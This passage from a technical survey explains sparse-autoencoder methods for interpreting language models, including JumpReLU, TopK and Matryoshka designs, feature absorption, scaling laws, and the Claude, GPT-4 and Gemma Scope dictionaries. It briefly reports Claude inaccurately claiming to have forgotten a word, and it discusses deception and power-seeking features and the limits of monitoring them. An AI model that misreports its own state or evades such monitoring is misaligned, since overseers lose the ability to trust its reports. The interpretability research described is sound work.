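where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The bracket is the gate, which equals 1 for an active feature and 0 for any other. The ReLU part gives the strength. Each row of $W_m$ is the matching row of $W_g$ times a learned scale, so the design adds only two parameters per feature.

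The gate jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it gives training no slope to follow. The loss therefore uses the gate's readings before the jump, $\pi = W_g(x - b_d) + b_g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate's readings. The last term penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from those readings, so that the gate opens for useful features. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the shrunken readings from affecting the learned directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term update the decoder, the results got worse.

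They compared gated and ordinary SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's open model Gemma-7B. They gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features because gated SAEs take up to 1.5 times as much computation to train. The gated SAEs still recovered more of the language model's loss at a given L0, and at many points in the models they needed half as many active features to recover the same share. Their reconstructions also had the right size on average. Human raters, who didn't know which SAE a feature came from, scored gated features 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, which is too small a difference to call them more interpretable. The L0 comparison may also overstate the gated SAEs' advantage somewhat, because ordinary SAEs tend to have many very weakly active features that raise L0 but contribute little. The paper acknowledges that pruning these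 features might close part of the gap with little computation.

### A learned threshold

A gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically the same as an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, the JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In an ordinary encoder, a negative bias removes the false readings that interference causes, but it lowers the true readings by the same amount. A threshold removes the false readings without changing the true ones.

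Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such an SAE with a separate threshold for each feature. They replaced the L1 penalty with the quantity it stands in for, the number of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0.$$

This loss seems impossible to train on. For almost any single activation, moving a threshold slightly changes neither the reconstruction nor the count, so the slope is zero. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly. When $\theta$ rises a little, the feature turns off on the few tokens whose readings were just above it. For one feature, the slope of the average loss is

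$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{d\theta} = \big(B(\theta) - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of readings at the threshold and $B(\theta)$ is the average increase in squared error when the feature turns off there. If $B(\theta)$ is larger than $\lambda$, those weak activations are worth their cost and training lowers the threshold. If it is smaller, training raises it. For a feature that overlaps with no others, $B(\theta) = \theta^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE ignores strengths below about 0.45 and reproduces a strength of 2 as exactly 2.

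Training estimates the slope using only the readings in a batch that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The encoder still applies the true jump when it computes strengths, but the gradient calculation treats the jump as a steep ramp as wide as the window. This substitution is a straight-through estimator. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because it contains fewer readings, but widening the window adds bias.

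Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features each at several points in Gemma 2 9B. They mainly measured how much the language model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. At equal L0, the loss rose less with JumpReLU SAEs than with gated ones, and by the same amount as with TopK SAEs or slightly less. Five raters judged 405 features and found those from the three kinds of SAE similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such features tend to be hard to interpret, but they never made up more than 0.06% of an SAE's features.

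### A fixed budget of features

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose L0 directly, without a sparsity penalty that would shrink the activations. Makhzani and Frey described autoencoders of this kind in 2014, and OpenAI applied them to language models in its 2024 scaling paper.

Features that never reach the top $k$ receive no gradient and stay dead. To revive them, TopK training usually adds a second, smaller loss that trains the dead features with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, to reproduce the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. This gives them a gradient towards the part of $x$ that the active features fail to reconstruct.

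With a fixed $k$, every token keeps the same number of readings, however complicated the token is. BatchTopK, described by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest readings across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number can vary between tokens. The table below shows how the rules treat the readings of four features on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A, readings 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | Token B, readings 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |
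|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.3 | 2.7, 1.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with $k = 2$ | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK can drop a strong feature on one token while keeping a weaker one on another. BatchTopK avoids this but makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule after training with a single fixed threshold: the smallest feature strength kept in each batch, averaged across batches. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every feature.

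On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK at the same average number of active features. The number of active features varied from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU by every measure on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was also lower than JumpReLU's, but it disturbed the language model's predictions less only at the smallest setting, an average of 16 active features per token. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the features were interpretable.

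The differences in accuracy are small, so convenience may matter as much. TopK and BatchTopK fix L0 by construction, but the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE depends on $\lambda$, and researchers may have to train several SAEs to get the L0 they want. They can instead penalise the distance from a target L0, but this does not guarantee that the SAE reaches it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used this penalty while adding noise to the encoder's readings. With a target of 256, L0 fell to 122 at one of the two highest noise levels and 203 at the other.

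### Feature splitting and absorption

All these comparisons measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of features, not whether the features are the right ones. They miss two problems that appear in larger dictionaries.

One defect is feature splitting. A concept with one feature in a small dictionary may have several narrower features in a larger one, as base64 did in Anthropic's one-layer model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting does little harm, since a person can recognise both features and combine them.

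The other problem, which Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption, is harder to notice. A feature that seems to represent a general concept fails to activate in certain cases that a more specific feature covers. They studied it with a spelling task because the right answers are known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations, on the residual stream at the new word. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, for the feature that best matched each probe.

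No SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did. Feature 6510 in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches, and a perfect classifier scores 1. But feature 6510 did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

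The direction of feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 did on other words, so it added about as much of the S direction to the residual stream. Chanin and colleagues then set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average of the others. Removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other. The effect disappeared when they took the S component out of its direction before removing it. So the model's knowledge that "short" starts with S was passing through feature 1085, the feature for the word itself.

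The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for everything else about "short", with both at right angles and of length 1. Whenever $f_2$ is present, $f_1$ is too. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where the detectors are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the directions are $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. For the activation $f_1 + f_2$, the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

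$$(1 - \delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$, but the total strength is $2 - \delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only $f_1$ is, the average penalty is proportional to $p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$. This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general feature does not activate on "short". In the proof, the second direction can be longer than 1. Requiring length 1 makes the reduction smaller, but the total strength on "short" still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

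Measuring sparsity by the number of active features instead of their total strength does not prevent absorption, because absorption reduces that number from two to one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope and some TopK SAEs of their own. On artificial data, weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one. When the two occurred together 95% of the time, the general feature came out at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

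Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The published rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token.

A feature with such gaps is unreliable for monitoring. If an SAE had a feature for deceptive text, a person might read the examples that activate it most strongly, conclude that it detects deception, and never learn which kinds it missed. The gaps also make interventions less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model reported by turning off one letter's feature and turning on another's. The edit worked completely for some words and had no effect on others.

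### Matryoshka SAEs

Smaller dictionaries have less absorption, but they also contain fewer specific features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to get the benefits of both by nesting dictionaries like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the full dictionary had 65,536 features. Its first 2,048 features also had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions:

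$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \big\|x - (W_d^{1:m} f_{1:m} + b_d)\big\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes, $1\!:\!m$ selects the first $m$ features and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the extra loss for dead features. A BatchTopK rule keeps the features sparse.

Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. If the general feature is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reproduces neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$, and its squared error is 2. If the general feature stays active, the error is 1. The larger dictionary cannot make up for the extra error that absorption causes in the smallest one. This protects against absorption only when the two features are in different nests. If both are among the first 2,048, the loss adds no extra penalty when the general feature is inactive.

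On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one feature per first letter, while BatchTopK SAEs needed three. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating a concept, meaning that removing its features damaged a classifier for that concept but not classifiers for others. Most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, whereas the scores of other designs often fell.

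With this change, reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either kind of reconstruction. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for most purposes, although the evidence comes mainly from automated scores.

Chanin and colleagues presented absorption as a fundamental limitation of extracting features by sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues answer that such defects come from short-sighted training objectives, which simple changes can correct. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is good evidence for their view in the case of first letters, but absorption is still measured only on that one spelling task. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later method for learning hierarchies of features, uses the same task. Nesting also does not guarantee the same useful features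 across training runs or levels of sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse features

An incorrect dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one. Suppose a model represents colour and shape independently, with separate directions for red, blue, triangle and square, and every token has one colour and one shape. A dictionary of these four features reconstructs each activation exactly, with two features active. A dictionary of "red triangle", "red square", "blue triangle" and "blue square" is the same size and also exact, but only one feature is active per token, so it would have a lower loss under any of the sparsity rules above. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 100 combinations but only 20 underlying features, so larger dictionaries have room for more of these combined features.

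Combined features such as "red triangle" and "red square" are similar because they share a component. If the directions for "red", "triangle" and "square" are at right angles, the two combined features have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Bussmann and colleagues therefore compared each feature with its closest neighbour in the dictionary and found much lower similarities in Matryoshka SAEs. This is indirect evidence that these SAEs combine fewer features, since a model's underlying features might also be close together.

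The sparsity penalty can cause mixed features, but *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that squared error can too, when a dictionary has too few features. For example, an SAE might have only one feature, while $f_1$ occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with $f_2$ on another 5%. If the SAE learns $f_1$ exactly, it misses $f_2$ on those 5%, for an average squared error of 0.050. If its direction tilts about 13 degrees towards $f_2$, it reconstructs $f_1$ slightly less well but captures part of $f_2$, and the average error falls to about 0.038. The best direction always lies between $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, so the SAE learns neither $f_1$ nor $f_1 + f_2$.

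In another of the paper's experiments, where features tended not to occur together, a stronger L1 penalty did not help, but an SAE with enough features learned the true ones. The remedy for hedging is therefore a larger dictionary, which makes absorption and combined features worse. A real SAE could have both hedging and absorption, since it may have too few features for rare concepts but enough to absorb common ones. Hedging is also likely in Matryoshka SAEs, because their smallest dictionaries must reconstruct everything with few features.

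Choosing L0 involves a similar conflict. Too low an L0 favours mixed features, as *Sparse but Wrong* showed. In the first-letter experiments, SAEs with a low L0 had features that were usually right when active but missed many cases, while those with a high L0 had features that caught more cases but were wrong more often when active. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also differed between letters. It was the lowest available for rare letters such as z and around 30 to 50 for others, so an L0 that suits one feature may be wrong for another in the same dictionary.

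## Scaling the dictionaries, in company laboratories and in the open

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features for a layer of only 512 neurons, and even the largest seemed to be missing some. Commercial language models are far bigger and cover far more subjects, so they probably have many more underlying features. At the start of 2024, nobody had publicly shown that an SAE could find interpretable features in such a model, or that training one was affordable. Anthropic published results for one of its commercial models in May 2024, and OpenAI did so for GPT-4 in June. Other groups have since trained dictionaries for open models and released them publicly.

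### What a large dictionary costs

An SAE learns from activations, which take up far more space than the text that produces them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents dictionaries for Alibaba's open Qwen models, reports that Qwen3.5-27B, a typical case, has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token's activation at one layer takes up about 10 kilobytes, so a billion tokens produce about 10 terabytes of activations at one layer and about 650 terabytes at all 64. Storing them is worthwhile for a team training several dictionaries on the same layer, because it then runs the language model only once. A team training only one dictionary can compute the activations during training and discard them.

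The dictionary also has to fit in memory. For $m$ features and activations of $n$ numbers, the encoder and decoder together have about $2mn$ weights. The SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 features each, or 840 million weights per layer. A set for all 64 layers has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the language model itself.

In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's activations, but if they had 10,000 numbers each, the dictionary would have 320 billion weights. That is too many for a single graphics processor, so Gao and colleagues split it into 512 parts. This complicates the TopK rule, because the strongest features on a token could be in any part. The parts have to exchange their strongest readings before the rule can pick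 the overall top $k$.

Each training step involves six matrix multiplications of roughly equal size. One computes the encoder's readings and has to include every feature, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be active. Sparsity lets the other five skip the inactive features, which cuts the total computation by up to a factor of six.

Even so, the compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of the dictionary halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Features don't get enough training if the dictionary is too large, and a dictionary that is too small has no room for rare ones. Researchers therefore train many small SAEs of different sizes for different lengths of time, then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results to choose the settings for the large run.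 Both companies used a scaling law, but they measured success differently.

### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so the SAEs took less compute to train, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. The residual stream also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so an SAE can find a whole feature even if several of those layers each contribute part of it.

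These were ordinary SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. To choose their size and training time, Templeton and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient fixed and treated a lower training loss as a sign of a better dictionary. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used. As the compute budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Dictionaries with a low loss had tended to have interpretable features, but the team called the loss an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one. Their caution was reasonable, because absorption and combined features can lower an SAE's loss while making its features worse.

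| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error.

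The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge, while text that activated it more weakly included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It was also the most active feature on average across the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE had been trained only on activations from text.

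Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature, meaning they fixed its strength while Claude was running, to test whether it affected what Claude wrote. Cunningham and colleagues had made a similar edit to Pythia, but took the new strength from another sentence instead of choosing it themselves. With the feature clamped to ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction carries the concept, because the researchers had worked out the feature's meaning only from text that activated it. But ordinary text never produces such a high value, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strengths.

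A feature for errors in computer code was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in directions written in English. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum with correct Python code as input, Claude produced an error message for an error that wasn't there. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. They also clamped a feature for addition while Claude was working out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function adds its inputs.

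Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were clear. To compare more typical features with neurons, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict their activations. The features scored significantly higher on average. They also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

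Even the largest dictionary was missing many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own feature depended mainly on how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. A concept was as likely as not to have a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

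A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A larger dictionary uses some of its extra features for concepts that a smaller one already covers. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

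Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take far more computation than Anthropic had used to train Claude 3 Sonnet. They considered this impractical and concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

Finding the relevant features among millions is also a problem. One way is to estimate how much each active feature contributes to a particular next token. The researchers computed how the token's score, relative to that of an alternative, would respond to a small change in the residual stream along the feature's direction, then multiplied this by the feature's strength. For example, they gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. Of the two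 features with the largest estimated effects, one represented a desire to be alone and the other sadness. In their case studies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of setting features to zero. The estimates are much faster to compute because setting features to zero requires a separate run for each feature and token.

Anthropic was particularly interested in features that might matter for safety. The dictionaries contained features for deception, flattery, bias, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since a model trained on many stories about betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal. When a feature is active matters more than whether it exists. In one experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude answered that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input.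 A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude's answer included the word and stated that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for honesty also produced an accurate answer.

Such cases don't show whether an SAE is the best tool for the job. A simpler method is to take the average activation on a few examples with a concept, subtract the average on a few examples without it, and steer the model along the difference. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues tried this with the same examples they had used to find features. It usually failed to change Claude's behaviour as intended, even where clamping a feature had worked. But they had used very few examples, and they noted that the method might do better with more.

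### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They chose a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was specialised in predicting the next token. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

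Using the TopK rule instead of an L1 penalty made scaling easier to study, because researchers could change the dictionary's size while keeping L0 fixed.

Dead features were a serious problem at this scale. In a test with 2 million features on GPT-2 small, up to 90% died when the researchers took no countermeasures. Two changes together prevented most of this. One is to start training with each feature's detector pointing in the same direction as the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder matrix then starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix, but the two can change independently afterwards. Anthropic researchers described the same method at about the same time. It probably works because an active feature then adds something that is already in the activation. If the detector and the added vector were unrelated, the feature would add a random vector at first, and training would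 tend to switch it off.

The other change is the auxiliary loss, which trains dead features on the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues usually multiplied it by 1/32 before adding it to the main loss. During training, they counted a feature as dead after about 10 million tokens without activating. The extra loss adds only about 10% to the computation, because it can reuse the encoder's readings. Only 7% of the features in the finished dictionary of 16 million were dead, which left about 15 million live features, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million.

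### The form of the scaling laws

To measure the reconstruction error, Gao and colleagues divided the squared error by the error one would get from always predicting the average activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than the average. In the conference version of their paper, published in 2025, Gao and colleagues give the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation as

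$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on the SAE as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. At one ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining, the formula gives an error of 0.31, and at one hundred-thousandth, 0.24. The small exponent means that progress is slow. Ten times as much computation removes about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that part would take about 3,800 times as much.

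The formula is a poor guide to the best size for a dictionary. What researchers want from an SAE is its features, not its reconstructions, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error just because it has more vectors to choose from. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs until they stopped improving, whatever the cost. For GPT-4, the error at that point depended on the number of features $m$ and the number active on each token $k$:

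$$L(m, k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln m - 0.042 \ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on $k$, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce it. The formula gives these errors:

| Features | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

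The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary the team trained. It suggests that part of each activation is not a sparse sum of features, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that activations may also contain other kinds of structure, or noise, which would be extremely hard for an SAE to reproduce. The formula holds only when $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

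Larger dictionaries also take longer to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before an SAE stopped improving grew roughly as $m^{0.65}$, where $m$ is the number of features. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about 57% more tokens and about three times as much computation. This pattern can't continue forever, because the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of features, and each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. The team did not have enough compute to train the dictionary of 16 million features to the point where it stopped improving.

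Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on smaller models with the same design as GPT-4. At the same $k$, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. If this trend holds, dictionaries will have to grow just to describe newer models as well as they describe older ones.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary captures

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with a dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining computation. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, the share of the loss recovered. That measure compares the reconstruction with a residual stream of zeros, which ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more informative.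 It implies that the reconstruction loses much of what the last 90% of the training computation had achieved, although two models with the same loss may not have the same abilities.

The team also tested whether larger dictionaries had better features, mainly on GPT-2 small. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a text or its language, and looked for the single feature that best solved each one. Larger dictionaries generally contained features that did better on these tasks. Removing a feature had a fairly narrow effect on the output. By one measure, it affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the possible next tokens at later positions, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream.

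Most features for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable to the researchers, even in randomly chosen examples. GPT-4's features were often more complex, such as one for algebraic rings or one for the same concept in several languages. But many random examples of its features did not yet fit a single meaning, and the researchers hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would solve this. They released their code, dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the features of both models.

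### Tools from independent researchers

OpenAI did not release the GPT-4 dictionary itself, and Anthropic kept its dictionaries for Claude private. Even with these dictionaries, outsiders could not have run experiments without access to the language models. To repeat or extend this kind of work, outsiders needed dictionaries for open models and software for training more.

People outside the large companies wrote much of that software, and they had also produced one of the first two demonstrations on language models. In early 2024, Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. His training code grew into SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading those made by others. The library is now a common way to distribute dictionaries. Google's download page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one of its newer collections, includes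 instructions for loading the dictionaries with SAELens.

EleutherAI built a training library, now called Sparsify, which largely follows OpenAI's TopK recipe. It computes activations during training instead of storing them, so they take up no disk space, even with a very large model. However, anyone comparing several settings must run the language model again each time.

Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Bloom, is the main public browser for features. Users can search the explanations for a word or go directly to a feature by its number. On the *Gemma-3-27B* page, for example, they can choose a layer and preview the features in its dictionary. They can also use the site to steer models with features. A dictionary on its own is just two large matrices. To find out what a feature responds to, someone has to run the model over a large amount of text and collect the examples, which Neuronpedia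 does once for everyone.

### Open collections for whole models

Most of the early dictionaries covered a small model or a single layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, by Tom Lieberum and colleagues, was a much larger collection for the company's open Gemma 2 models. *Making LLMs Explainable* describes its release for the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions. Gemma Scope has more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, covering every layer of these two models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Most layers have SAEs for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream.

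Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Few academic groups had the resources for this. Many later studies used its dictionaries instead of training their own, including the study in which Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption. Some of the most widely used open dictionaries therefore come from a large company, although independent researchers wrote much of the software for using them.

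Other groups released dictionaries for Meta's Llama models. In October 2024, OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, published Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each dictionary has about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, trained SAEs on much larger models, but on only one layer of each. In 2025, it released dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

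*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended DeepMind's collection to the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. At four depths in each model, the residual stream also has a dictionary of about a million features. Endigest's automatically generated summary of DeepMind's announcement gives the total as more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data.

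The new collection addresses several problems with earlier SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the team used Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. JumpReLU SAEs are also known to learn features that are active too often, so McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on such features and eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. They also made a second version of each dictionary for the chat model by continuing to train the original on the chat model's answers to prompts from public collections of conversations. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude, by contrast, had been trained without any text in the chat format.

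Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and some dictionaries that cover several layers at once. Dictionaries that cover several layers take especially large amounts of compute to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to its own layer and to every later one, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. If each layer has the same number of features, a transcoder for a 40-layer model needs about four times as many weights as one for a 20-layer model. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. To save time, they assembled the starting weights from dictionaries already trained on single layers, leaving out features too similar to ones from earlier layers.

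*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers seven newer models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Its collection has 14 groups of TopK SAEs, each with one SAE for every layer of a model. Six of the seven models account for 464 SAEs. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer. For these, the collection also has wider dictionaries, with about 131,000 features for a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, to capture finer distinctions.

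Open collections now cover many more models and layers than the published work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but their dictionaries are much smaller. The largest in Gemma Scope 2 has about a million features, compared with 16 million for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude. If the relationship Templeton and colleagues found in Claude holds for other models, a dictionary with 80,000 live features would usually have separate features only for concepts that occur at least once in about 80,000 tokens. That is enough for common topics and grammar, but probably not for most individual people or places.

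In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team had lowered the priority of fundamental research on tools like SAEs. They were more interested in analysing circuits and using SAEs to investigate strange model behaviour than in designing new kinds of SAE. They hoped others would use Gemma Scope 2 to study open problems, including how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks.

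## Tests of whether the features are the right units

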